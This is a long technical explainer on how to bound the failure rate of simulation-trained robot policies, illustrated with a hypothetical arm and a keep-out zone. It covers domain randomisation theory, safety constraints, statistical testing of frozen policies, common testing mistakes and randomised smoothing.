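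Fickinger and colleagues also considered the case where the real robot lies outside the simulator's class. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all states and commands, between the real and the fitted probabilities of what happens next. Their theorem adds a penalty of 4H²Δ to the gap, although their proof supports the smaller 2H²Δ. Even with the smaller penalty, when H is 400 steps, Δ must be below 0.00125 for the penalty to be less than the largest possible loss. Δ can also be large when the simulator is nearly right. If the simulator and the robot both move without randomness, and the same command takes them from the same state to even slightly different states, Δ takes its maximum value of 1.

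### Linear systems and stability

Guarantees get much sharper for linear systems. In the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the state x follows

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise,

the command is u = Kx for some matrix K, and the cost is a weighted sum of the squares of x and u. The designer doesn't know A and B and estimates them from N experiments. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared three ways to choose K. One treats the estimate as exact. Robust control minimises the worst shortfall over a region that contains the true system with high probability. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over the same region.

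They proved that with enough data, the excess cost of the randomised controller falls as 1/N, where N is the number of experiments. This is the best rate any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. Their bound for robust control also falls as 1/N but has a larger coefficient, which they suspect reflects a real loss in performance from preparing for the worst case. The width of the randomisation region shrinks as 1/√N, so four times as many experiments halve it. This is one of the few principled rules for choosing a width, but it covers only estimation errors, not changes such as a knocked camera.

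With little data, treating the estimate as exact can leave the system unstable. In one example, the error grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step without control, but the estimated factor is 1.01. The best controller for the estimate reduces the true factor only to 1.0076, so the error still doubles about every 92 steps. A robust controller designed for any region between 0.3 and 1.8 that contains the true value stabilises the system. In simulations with 500 random seeds, the randomised controller also needed fewer experiments to stabilise a three-state system than the controller that treated the estimate as exact.

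The paper does not prove this last advantage, because its analysis cannot rule out that, with a wide distribution, the randomised controller has very high costs near the true system and does well elsewhere. The proof by Chen and colleagues has the same problem, since the real world may account for all of the loss.

Minimising the average cost forces a linear system to be stable at almost every sensor setting in the range. An unstable linear system has infinite cost, so a controller that fails to stabilise some part of the range that has positive probability has infinite average cost. This stability guarantee is the strongest that training alone provides, and it depends on the penalty being infinite. If the penalty is finite, such as 1 or 10 points for entering the keep-out zone, training can produce a policy that sometimes enters the zone in exchange for working faster elsewhere.

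In practice, the optimiser works with a finite sample of systems. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that simple gradient descent finds the best controller for such a sample, and that the difference from the true average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The proof requires the systems to be extremely similar. If the trace of the system's cost matrix, a standard measure of its cost, is 10 and B is of ordinary size, the matrices may differ by only about 6 × 10⁻¹². In the paper's experiments, gradient descent worked with much larger differences, converging on a pendulum whose mass and length varied by 25%. The paper reports no failures due to differences between the systems except when no single controller could stabilise them all.

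*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, September 2026) presents a method that keeps all the sampled systems stable throughout the optimisation. The method starts from a controller that stabilises all of them and computes a direction in which to improve it. For each system, a small enough step in that direction preserves stability. Because there are finitely many systems, one step size greater than zero works for all of them.

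This guarantee covers the sampled systems, but not the ones between them. For example, two systems might each have two state variables. In the first system, the next value of the first variable is three times the second variable, and the next value of the second variable is zero. In the second system, the variables swap roles. Both systems bring any error to zero within two steps. In the system halfway between them, each variable's next value is 1.5 times the other variable, so an error that is equal in both variables grows by half at every step. Covering the systems between the samples requires a separate argument, such as the set-based methods in a later section.

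### When the unknown is in the sensor

Nearly all of this theory concerns unknown dynamics and assumes that the policy receives the true state. The bench arm has the opposite problem, with known dynamics and unknown sensors. Some of the theory still carries over if one treats the readings as the state. If each reading corresponds to exactly one state under a given setting ξ, then

oₜ₊₁ = g(f(g⁻¹(oₜ, ξ), aₜ), ξ),

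where g⁻¹ recovers the state from the reading. From the policy's side, a change of sensor now looks like a change of dynamics. A wrong scale factor on a sensor fits this pattern. So does a delay of a whole number of steps, once the state includes the recent commands, because the delay determines which old command moves the present reading.

A constant bias also fits the formula, but it exposes a gap in the theory. Suppose a joint moves exactly as far as commanded, but its encoder reads b too high. A command to move by a raises the reading by a, whatever b is. Biases of +b and −b therefore produce the same readings after the same commands, so even a policy with memory has to behave identically under both. Chen and colleagues remark that their results extend to rewards that depend on the hidden setting. That extension could help here only if the policy observed its rewards while running, and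 an installed arm receives none. The policy needs a second sensor, such as the camera in the earlier comparison.

The same obstacle affects fitting μ to data. Fickinger and colleagues show that when the recordings cannot distinguish between parameters, the estimate approaches a set of equally good explanations instead of a single one. The arm's own joint readings would leave every value of b in that set. The method also needs recordings of true states, but the arm's logs contain only sensor readings. An external measuring system would solve both problems while it was installed.

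Stability results still hold when a sensor is biased, but they do not rule out the harm the bias can cause. Suppose the controller for the example system commands −0.5 times the reading. The system then multiplies its error by 0.55 at each step, with or without a bias, so it is stable. But if the reading is 10 millimetres too high, the system comes to rest about 11 millimetres from the target, so a stable arm can stay inside the keep-out zone indefinitely.

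Noise and overexposed images break the one-to-one match between readings and states, so the policy has to estimate the state from its history. The classical version of this problem is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, in which the controller acts on an estimate computed from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the optimal LQG controller can have an arbitrarily small stability margin, so a slight error in the model can make it unstable. A guarantee proved for a controller that receives the true state may therefore fail when the controller receives an estimate instead.

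### Adding a safety constraint

The obvious fix is to separate safety from reward. In the constrained version of the problem, each step has a cost, for instance 1 inside the keep-out zone and 0 outside, and training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below d. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a policy can satisfy this constraint in simulation and violate it on the robot. One reason is that simulators are only approximate, and the other is that the constraint limits only the average cost. Both can lead to violations even when every simulator is close to reality.

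For example, suppose the simulated camera's yaw varies by only ±0.1 degrees, which shifts the apparent position of objects a metre away by at most 1.75 millimetres. Training rewards short paths, and the shortest path runs along the edge of the zone. The constraint allows the gripper to enter the zone in 5% of episodes on average. A policy that cannot infer the yaw does best by leaving a clearance of 1.57 millimetres. It then enters the zone whenever the yaw exceeds 0.09 degrees towards the zone, which happens in exactly 5% of episodes.

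If the policy is installed on an arm whose camera is off by 0.1 degrees in that direction, the gripper enters the zone in every episode, although no simulated camera was more than 0.2 degrees from the real one. Tightening the constraint to zero entries raises the clearance to 1.75 millimetres, which keeps this arm's gripper out. But an arm with a yaw of 0.11 degrees, just outside the training range, still enters the zone every time because its gripper strays by 1.92 millimetres. Small differences between simulator and robot produce small differences in position, but the failure rate jumps from 0 to 1 when the gripper crosses the zone's boundary.

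SPiDR, whose name stands for sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation, adds a safety margin to the cost. Its starting point is the inequality

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] × average of W(s, a).

Here W(s, a) measures how far the simulator's prediction of the next state is from what the real robot would do, averaged over the states and commands that come up in simulation. L is the steepest rate at which the expected future cost changes with the state, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later steps. As and colleagues proved that if training adds a penalty for the largest W over all the simulators to the cost at every step, and the total still meets the limit d, then the policy meets d on the real robot. Of the results here, this theorem comes closest to what a safety case needs, because it limits the cost itself and does not require the real robot to match any of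 the simulators.

Nobody knows L or W without data from the real robot. In the example above, L is infinite, because an arbitrarily small change in position can change the cost from 0 to 1. Random motion smooths this jump and makes L finite. If the gripper's position at the critical moment has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, the probability of entering changes by up to 0.08 per millimetre. With γ at 0.99 and simulators that are wrong by only a tenth of a millimetre per step, the added term is about 0.8, far above the 0.001 allowed for the bench arm.

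As and colleagues therefore replace the unknown term with an estimate. At each step, they run several randomly chosen simulators from the same state with the same command, measure the variance of the predicted next states and multiply it by a constant λ. The policy receives a larger penalty where the simulators disagree, so it learns to avoid those situations. This requires only a small change to an ordinary training program. They report that policies trained this way met their safety constraints on two real robots without prior training on them, and performed their tasks as well as or better than policies trained with plain randomisation.

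The formal guarantee depends on λ being large enough, and how large depends on how far the simulators are from reality. Disagreement among simulators is also a poor measure of errors they share. If none of them models how the camera post flexes, they all agree and the penalty is zero.

A more basic problem for the bench arm is that the penalty is zero everywhere. A sensor setting changes the readings but not what the arm does in a given state after a given command, so simulators that differ only in their sensors predict the same next state. The builders could instead compare the next states under different settings when the policy chooses the command from the readings, f(s, π(g(s, ξ))). That comparison would detect a turned camera, but these dynamics depend on the policy, so the proof would need reworking.

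### Average, tail and worst case

Training can also minimise a different objective. The previous section compared policy A, which fails in 50 of every 1,000 episodes when the yaw is in one particular sixtieth of its range and never elsewhere, with policy B, which fails in 0.9 of every 1,000 episodes at every yaw. Which policy looks better depends on the objective. The table gives failures per 1,000 episodes, with the objectives ordered from least to most cautious.

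| Objective | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all settings | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Entropic risk, t = 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Entropic risk, t = 100 | 12.4 | 0.90 |
| Average over the worst 5% of settings | 16.7 | 0.90 |
| Worst setting | 50 | 0.90 |

Entropic risk is (1/t) log E[exp(tJ)], where J is the cost at one setting, here the failure rate. As t approaches zero, it approaches the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the worst case. In their work on policy gradients, Fujinami and colleagues trained a pendulum controller on this objective with t = 1. Training converged, though they have not proved that it always will. The choice of t matters because, at failure rates as small as those in the table, entropic risk with t = 1 barely differs from the average and is still lower for policy A.

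Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent, has a more direct meaning, but it wastes data. With a 5% tail, only 50 of every 1,000 simulated settings affect an update, and the algorithm has to estimate which 50 from noisy outcomes. A method by Queeney and Benosman, cited by As and colleagues, trains on risk measures from the same broad family. It did well on a standard benchmark but lacks a formal safety guarantee.

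Worst-case training would suit the keep-out zone best if the algorithm could find the worst setting. Random search over 100 yaws misses policy A's bad band 19% of the time, and with twelve sensor numbers, a bad region can be a far smaller share of the possible settings. Even at a yaw inside the band, it takes 59 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Training against the worst setting found so far improves the policy, but it bounds the worst case only if the search provably covers every setting. Set-based training covers every setting by enclosing them all at once, but it gives looser bounds and requires smaller networks.

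The bench arm's builders have good reasons to use sensor randomisation, and perhaps one of the more cautious objectives, but neither gives them the 1 in 1,000 limit they need. To get a limit from the theorems, they would have to know how far their simulator is from the arm and, for most of the results, show that training had found the best possible policy. For the average bound they chose, they can instead freeze the finished policy and count its failures on fresh sensor settings, without knowing how it was trained.

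## Bounding the failure rate by testing the finished policy

The bench arm's builders can now test their claim that, for sensor settings drawn uniformly from their ranges, the gripper enters the keep-out zone in at most 1 episode in 1,000. They run the policy many times in the simulator and count the failures. This works for a network of any size because the test uses only whether each randomly sampled episode succeeds or fails.

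### From a count of failures to a bound

The builders first freeze the policy. They choose a number of episodes n and a permitted error rate δ, here 0.05. For each episode they draw a new sensor setting from the test distribution D and a new arrangement of parts, reset the simulator, run the policy and record whether the gripper entered the zone. At the end they have k failures in n episodes.

If the episodes are independent and the true failure probability is p, then k follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit, which two statisticians published in 1934, is the largest p that makes so low a count reasonably likely:

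p̄ = the largest p for which P(at most k failures in n episodes) ≥ δ.

The limit falls below the true failure probability in at most 5% of uses, whatever n and p are. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) points out that shortcuts based on the normal distribution do not have this property. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the most common shortcut gives an upper limit of zero.

The calculation is simplest when there are no failures. A policy with failure probability p gets through n episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The builders need this to be at most δ, so

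n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

Showing that the failure rate is below p = 0.001 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 2,995 failure-free episodes. At 20 seconds each, they would take about 17 hours on a physical arm, and less in simulators running in parallel. The number of episodes needed at this confidence is about 3/p, so a target ten times stricter needs ten times as many. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this rule to a target of 10⁻⁹, which requires three billion runs. At 20 seconds per run, one arm would need about 1,900 years.

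A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 episodes, and one that allows five needs about 10,500. Allowing more failures makes a good policy more likely to pass. Policy B from the earlier sections meets the target, with 0.9 failures per 1,000 episodes, but it has only a 7% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a failure. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the builders would need a test of about 600,000 episodes. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes has a 74% chance of passing the 2,995-episode test. Randomising the sensors in training can lower the true failure rate enough for a policy to pass a test of practical length, although the calculation itself does not depend on how the policy was trained.

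A bound can also be computed from the training data. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) trains a probability distribution over policies and bounds its expected cost in new environments. The bound includes a penalty for how far training has moved that distribution from one chosen beforehand. In one example with 100 training environments, the method guaranteed a success rate of at least 82.2% with 99% confidence, and extensive sampling put the true rate at about 91.3%. A separate test on 100 new environments, with nine failures, would have given almost the same guarantee. However, a failure limit of 17.8% is far above the bench arm's 0.1%, and the penalty tends to be large for large networks.

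### Bounds on distance and cost

Counting failures discards information, because an episode in which the gripper stops a millimetre short of the zone counts the same as one in which it stays 20 centimetres away. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) shows how to bound other quantities from the same kind of test. Let J be a number that measures how badly an episode went, such as how many millimetres the gripper strayed towards the zone from its normal path.

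The value at risk at level τ is the smallest cost that an episode stays at or below with probability at least τ. To bound it, the builders sort the n observed costs and take the k-th smallest, where k is the smallest index for which

P(at most k − 1 successes in n trials) ≥ 1 − δ, with success probability τ.

With 2,995 episodes and 95% confidence, the 21st-largest deviation bounds the 99% value at risk, and the largest deviation bounds the 99.9% value at risk. If the normal path stays six centimetres from the zone and the largest observed deviation is four centimetres, the builders can claim that the gripper stays at least two centimetres outside the zone in 99.9% of episodes.

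The expected cost is harder to bound, because a rare and enormous cost that never appeared in the test could raise the average by any amount. The method therefore needs a known maximum cost. It computes

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

removes the cheapest fraction ε of the results and replaces them with the maximum. For 2,995 episodes, ε is 2.2%. If the cost is simply 1 for entering the zone and 0 otherwise, and no episode fails, this formula gives a failure limit of 2.2%, which is 22 times the Clopper–Pearson limit. Getting it down to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million episodes.

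Vincent and colleagues bound the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of episodes, in the same way. For the worst 5%, the assumed maximum makes up 45% of the weight in the bound after 2,995 episodes, so the bound depends heavily on an unmeasured number. In their simulations of walking and swimming robots, with 100 episodes per bound, all the bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. The bounds on value at risk and failure probability were close to the true values, but those on expected cost and conditional value at risk were fairly loose. All these results assume that the simulator is exact, an assumption that a later section discusses.

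### Testing a grid of noise levels

GS and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson limit to test twelve policies as a customer might, with access only to their inputs and outputs. They used three simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one, a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In the other two, a point-shaped robot or a car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. For each task, they trained one policy with each of four algorithms: PPO, TRPO and a "Lagrangian" version of each, which penalises unsafe behaviour during training. An episode counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or if its safety cost exceeded 100.

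They added noise to the state readings and to the commands, each at 0, 5 or 10% of the quantity's range, which gave nine combinations. They ran 10,000 episodes per policy in each combination. A combination passed if the upper limit on its failure rate was at most 5%.

When nine limits each have 90% confidence, the chance that all nine are correct is below 90%. To keep the overall confidence at 90%, GS and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of cells, so each limit needs 98.9% confidence. For a nine-cell grid at the bench arm's target, the correction less than doubles the number of failure-free episodes needed in each cell, from 2,995 to 5,191.

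Without noise, only two of the twelve policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. The four-legged robot failed in 0.81% of episodes, with an upper limit of 1.04%, and the point robot failed in 2.87%, with an upper limit of 3.28%. The car policy trained with the same algorithm failed in 4.60% of episodes, but its upper limit of 5.10% was slightly too high to pass. If this had been the only cell tested, its limit would have been about 4.9%, and it would have passed. The car policy trained with ordinary PPO completed its task in every episode but exceeded its safety budget in 19.5% of them.

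Noise in the readings made even the best policies fail often. The table gives failure rates in per cent for the three TRPO-Lagrangian policies under Gaussian noise on the state readings, with no noise on the commands.

| Robot | Type of failure | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Task or safety | 0.81 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Four-legged | Safety only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Point | Task or safety | 2.87 | 38.9 | 67.4 |
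| Point | Safety only | 2.09 | 11.2 | 15.2 |
| Car | Task or safety | 4.60 | 74.1 | 83.4 |
| Car | Safety only | 3.00 | 14.2 | 14.2 |

None of the twelve policies passed in any cell with Gaussian or uniform noise on the readings. Noise on the commands alone had less effect on the point robot, which still passed at the 10% level, but it raised the four-legged robot's failure rate to 36%.

The safety-only rows are closer to the bench arm's claim, which covers only entries into the keep-out zone. The four-legged robot never broke its safety limit in these cells, though it usually failed its task. For the other two robots, the safety failure rate rose roughly five- to sevenfold. This noise varied during the episode, so the results do not show what a constant encoder bias or a turned camera would do.

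GS and colleagues draw the passing cells as a region and call it the operational design domain, the conditions under which the policy is safe to use, but their statistical guarantee covers only the nine combinations they tested. A policy that fails whenever the camera's yaw is between 1.4 and 1.6 degrees would pass a test at every whole degree, no matter how many episodes the test included. The builders can't fill these gaps by assuming that a larger disturbance always does more harm, because delaying the PPO car policy's commands by five steps lowered its failure rate from 19.5% to 12.4%. They can avoid gaps by sampling settings at random from the whole box around each grid point, but the limit then applies to the average failure rate over the box.

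### One robot keeps one sensor setting

As in the earlier example of 100 identical arms, an average failure rate of 0.1% can hide large differences between camera offsets. If the policy fails in 10% of episodes at 1% of offsets and never at the others, the average is accurate for a large fleet, but a workshop whose camera has one of the bad offsets will have a 10% failure rate until someone moves the camera.

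The builders' test cannot detect this because it uses each setting only once, so the failures look exactly like those of a policy that fails in 0.1% of episodes at every setting. Running more episodes of the same kind makes the average more precise but gives no information about how the failures are distributed across settings.

To get that information, the builders have to run many episodes at each setting. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, do this for policies that must cope with unknown conditions, such as a drone in varying wind. They draw a set of environments at random, train on some of them and keep the rest for verification. They collect many runs in each verification environment and compute a lower limit on the policy's performance there. They then use these limits to bound the probability that the policy will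 perform worse than a stated level in a new environment. A single confidence level covers the uncertainty from both the limited number of environments and the limited number of runs in each. Users can also exclude the worst few environments, which raises the guaranteed performance but also increases the share of environments that may fall short of it.

A simple version of this test for the bench arm would take 3.5 million episodes. Suppose the builders want to show that at most 1% of settings have a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. If they divide the 5% permitted error equally between the two sources of uncertainty, they need 368 random settings with 9,593 failure-free episodes at each.

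An extremely reliable policy can be tested with fewer episodes. About 300,000 failure-free episodes, each with a fresh setting, bound the average failure rate at 1 in 100,000. This means that at most 1% of settings have a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, since otherwise the average would be higher. But this test allows no failures, whereas the larger test can be designed to tolerate a few bad settings.

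Even with both results, a particular workshop could still have one of the bad settings. The most direct remedy is to test the installed arm itself, with nobody near the keep-out zone. If it completes 2,995 independent episodes without a failure, the builders have an upper limit on that arm's failure rate, valid as long as its sensors and working conditions stay the same.

### When the settings in use follow a different distribution

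A failure rate measured under one distribution can be badly wrong under another. When GS and colleagues made what they call a mild change to the layout of the car's surroundings, the PPO policy's failure rate rose from 19.5% to 90.9%.

If the settings in use follow a known distribution Q, the builders can correct their bound. Let q and d be the probability densities of Q and of the test distribution D. With r(ξ) as the failure probability at setting ξ, the average failure rate in use is

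average of r under Q = average of (q/d) × r under D ≤ M × average of r under D,

where M is the largest value of the density ratio q/d. The builders therefore multiply their limit by M.

This correction can raise the limit a lot. Without the six encoder biases, the bench arm's sensor setting has six numbers. Suppose the builders tested settings spread uniformly over the six-dimensional box, but the settings in use are spread uniformly over a smaller box inside it, with half the width in each dimension. The smaller box has 1/64 of the volume, so the density there is 64 times as high and the limit rises from 0.1% to 6.4%. The full factor is needed because all the failures could lie inside the smaller box, which would make the failure rate there 64 times the average over the larger box. If the six encoder biases also keep to half their ranges, the factor is 4,096 and the corrected limit is above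 100%.

To get a limit of 0.1% for every such half-width box, the builders would need about 192,000 failure-free episodes across the original box. If the settings in use can fall outside the tested range, the density ratio is infinite and the correction gives no limit.

One version of the method in *PAC-Bayes Control* allows for some change in distribution. In one example, the guarantee covers any new distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of difference) from the original is at most 0.0819. For a uniform distribution on a smaller box, the divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the volumes, so the guarantee would cover a smaller box only if it kept at least 92% of the original volume.

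### Smaller boxes, worst-case search and rare failures

The builders can test smaller regions separately. Halving each of the six ranges gives 64 boxes, and with the Bonferroni correction, each box needs 7,152 failure-free episodes for a limit of 0.1%. The total of about 458,000 is more than the 192,000 above, but a failure in one box counts only against that box. If one box does badly, the builders can exclude it from the claim and keep the others, and a workshop that can measure its sensor setting knows which limit applies. The method does not scale to all twelve sensor numbers, which would need 4,096 boxes and some 46 million episodes. Each limit still bounds only the average failure rate over the settings in its box.

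Another approach is to use an optimiser to search for the worst setting, with each new test chosen based on the results so far. If the search finds a setting where the failure rate exceeds the bound, the bound does not hold for every setting. Finding no such setting does not prove the bound, because the search may have missed one.

In experiments by GS and colleagues, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the four-legged robot failed in 91% of episodes under uniform random noise at the 5% level, but in only 3.1% under an "adversarial" disturbance of up to 6% of the readings. The worst disturbance of up to 6% must do at least as much harm as random disturbances of up to 5%, so either the two percentages refer to different scales or the adversarial method missed most of the harmful disturbances.

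Purely random search gives a guarantee, though a weaker one. If the builders measure the failure rate accurately at 299 random settings, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all settings are worse than the worst one they tested. This is the value-at-risk bound applied to settings instead of episodes.

When failures are rare, random testing spends nearly all its time on runs without a failure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and about 280,000 to see 100.

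Importance sampling reduces this waste by testing suspect settings more often and giving their results less weight. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) first train a simple model to predict where failures occur, then draw a share α of the tests from the suspect region and the rest from the usual distribution of settings. They weight each failure by the setting's density under the usual distribution divided by its density under the mixture used for testing. Because a share 1 − α of the tests comes from the usual distribution, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α), even if the model has picked the wrong region.

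Weighted failures no longer follow a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson limit does not apply. Dietrich and colleagues use a different one:

p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Z is the average weighted result and V its sample variance.

Policy A fails in 5% of episodes within one band, which covers 1/60 of the yaw range, and never fails outside it. If the builders know where that band is and draw half the tests from it, they need only about 1/31 as many episodes as ordinary sampling to estimate the average failure rate equally precisely.

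For a policy that almost never fails, however, proving a limit takes fewer episodes with plain counting than with the weighted formula, because the formula's last term remains even when there are no failures. With α at one half, the builders would need 17,216 failure-free episodes to prove a limit of 0.1%, compared with 2,995 for plain counting. Even with α close to zero, they would need about 8,600. The weighted limit is more useful when failures do occur and the builders need to know whether the failure rate is just below the target.

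Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to brake behind another car. They took the supposedly safe starting conditions from a model with strong braking, then tested with weaker braking. The failures were close to the edge of the supposedly safe region, and the weighted limit approached the true failure rate faster than the binomial one. DNV, the assurance company where one of the paper's authors works, reports in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the method also gave lower variance and tighter limits for a simulated drone. DNV adds that the guarantee still depends on how accurate the test setup is and on the choice of the normal operating distribution.

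The number of tests falls much further if the builders can prove that most settings are safe. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a proof that covers everything except a region with probability w. The overall failure rate is then w times the failure rate inside that region. If w is 1%, the bench arm can fail in up to 10% of episodes in the region and still meet its target, and 29 failure-free episodes there are enough to show that it does. If w is 0.1% or less, no tests are needed. This calculation requires exact knowledge of the distribution of settings and a proof that covers everything outside the region.

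### Mistakes that void the bound

The tests above are simple enough to run with a short script, but several common practices invalidate the result, usually without any visible sign.

Reusing test settings can make a retrained policy look more reliable than it is. Suppose the policy fails at three settings, and the builders add those settings to the training data, retrain and repeat the test with the same random seed. The new policy may pass because it has learned those particular cases. The second test needs new settings that played no part in training.

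Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass, even with fresh settings every time. If the builders make ten policies, each with a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000, and test each one on 2,995 fresh episodes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg over. They computed a bound for each of 20 plans from 30 runs and chose the plan with the lowest bound. The bound for the chosen plan held less than the stated 80% of the time, because the selection favoured plans that had done well by chance.

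Their correction requires each of m bounds to hold with a higher confidence, (1 − δ)^(1/m). For ten candidate policies at 95% overall confidence, each needs 5,273 failure-free episodes instead of 2,995. Choosing a policy using one set of episodes and then certifying only that policy on a fresh set usually takes fewer episodes.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use a method that allows several attempts without this correction. They use it to choose the safety margin for a safety filter, software that changes a policy's commands when they would lead to a violation. After freezing the policy, they test candidate margins in an order fixed in advance, each on fresh episodes, stop at the first failure, and use the last margin that passed. The bench arm's builders could choose a speed limit this way, starting with the slowest. They would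 choose an unsafe speed only if the first unsafe speed in the sequence passed its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Adding episodes after a disappointing result causes a similar problem. Suppose the builders see one failure in 2,995 episodes and continue to 4,742, where one failure is allowed. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has a 7.6% chance of passing at one stage or the other, instead of 5%. GS and colleagues suggest running more episodes only while a pass still looks possible. Giving up early doesn't increase the chance of passing a bad policy, but if the builders may accept the policy at several stages, they have to divide the permitted 5% between those stages beforehand.

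Episodes must also be independent. Running 100 episodes at each of 30 randomly drawn sensor settings saves time, but it is not equivalent to running 3,000 independent episodes. If the policy always fails at 1% of settings, its average failure rate is ten times the target, yet there is a 74% chance that the 30 settings include none of those. A programming error can also reduce the number of independent episodes. If 16 parallel simulators start from the same random seed, 2,995 episodes contain only about 187 different ones, and the correct upper limit on the failure rate is 1.6% instead of 0.1%. On a physical arm, a warming motor or a part left out of place can cause one episode to affect another.

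Finally, the bound applies only to the policy the builders tested. Kushwaha and Biron set their filter's margin to cover 95% of the prediction errors made while one policy was running. With policies trained later, the margin covered as little as 3% of the errors on simulated quadrotor drones and 0.2% on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, because those policies chose different actions. If the bench arm's builders retrain the network, compress it to run faster or change the software that passes on its commands, they have a new policy in the closed loop and need to run another 2,995 test episodes.

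## Certificates from noise added while the robot runs

The tests in the previous section give an upper bound on the average failure rate over many sensor settings, but a workshop with one arm and one crooked camera needs a bound for its own setting. Randomised smoothing provides one for some kinds of sensor error. The builders add random noise of a known size to the policy's readings whenever the arm runs, and measure how often the noisy policy fails at a single sensor setting. A theorem then uses that failure rate to bound the noisy policy's failure rate at each nearby setting.

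### How known noise hides a small error

Suppose a sensor reports one number, and software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ before the policy receives it. If the sensor also reads too high by b, the bell curve of numbers the policy receives shifts up by b. When b is much smaller than σ, the shifted and original curves overlap almost completely, so the policy receives nearly the same distribution of inputs. The probability of a good outcome therefore cannot change much, regardless of how the policy responds to each input.

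The largest possible change is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability of a good outcome when the sensor is accurate. A sensor that reads too high makes large inputs more likely, so it does the most harm if the largest inputs are exactly those that lead to a bad outcome. The good outcomes then come from all inputs below a threshold, which lies σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true reading. (Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.) Moving the curve up by b leaves a probability of

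Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ)

below the threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about telling two distributions apart, proves that no other arrangement of good and bad inputs does worse. If p is 0.99 and b is half of σ, the probability of a good outcome is still at least 0.966. With several readings, b becomes the length of the error vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

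The technique comes from image classification, where a smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, restate the standard guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and every other label has at most p_B, the answer stays the same for every error no longer than

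(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so the guarantee works for networks of any size.

### Fresh noise at every step

A classifier sees one picture, but the bench arm's policy reads its sensors 400 times in a 20-second episode, and each command affects later readings. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantee to this case. In policy smoothing, software adds fresh Gaussian noise to the readings at every step, and the policy acts on the noisy readings. An adversary may also change the readings by δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_T, as long as the whole sequence stays within a budget B:

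√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B.

They proved that any outcome with a probability of at least p without the adversary still has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

with it. The outcome can be any event in the episode, such as the gripper staying out of the keep-out zone. If a bad outcome has a probability of at most q without the adversary, the corresponding upper limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ).

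This is the same formula as for a single reading, but it needed a new proof. The classifier's proof compares two bell curves with the same shape but different centres. An adversary who watches the robot can choose δ₂ after seeing the first command. That command depends on the first noise draw, so the altered readings no longer follow a shifted bell curve. Ordinary faults can have the same effect. If a lens distorts more towards the edge of the picture, the error at each step depends on where the earlier noise has sent the gripper.

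Kumar and colleagues first show that an adversary gains nothing by acting at random. They then work backwards from the end of the episode. Given everything up to a given step, the remaining noise is still Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, so only the total size of the remaining changes matters. In the worst case, the last two changes therefore do no more harm than one earlier change of the same total size. Repeating this argument moves the adversary's whole budget into a single reading at the first step, where the classifier's proof applies.

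They also show that the limit is exact in the worst case, using a one-step game in which the policy picks the losing action whenever its first reading exceeds a threshold. A better guarantee therefore needs extra assumptions about the robot or the policy.

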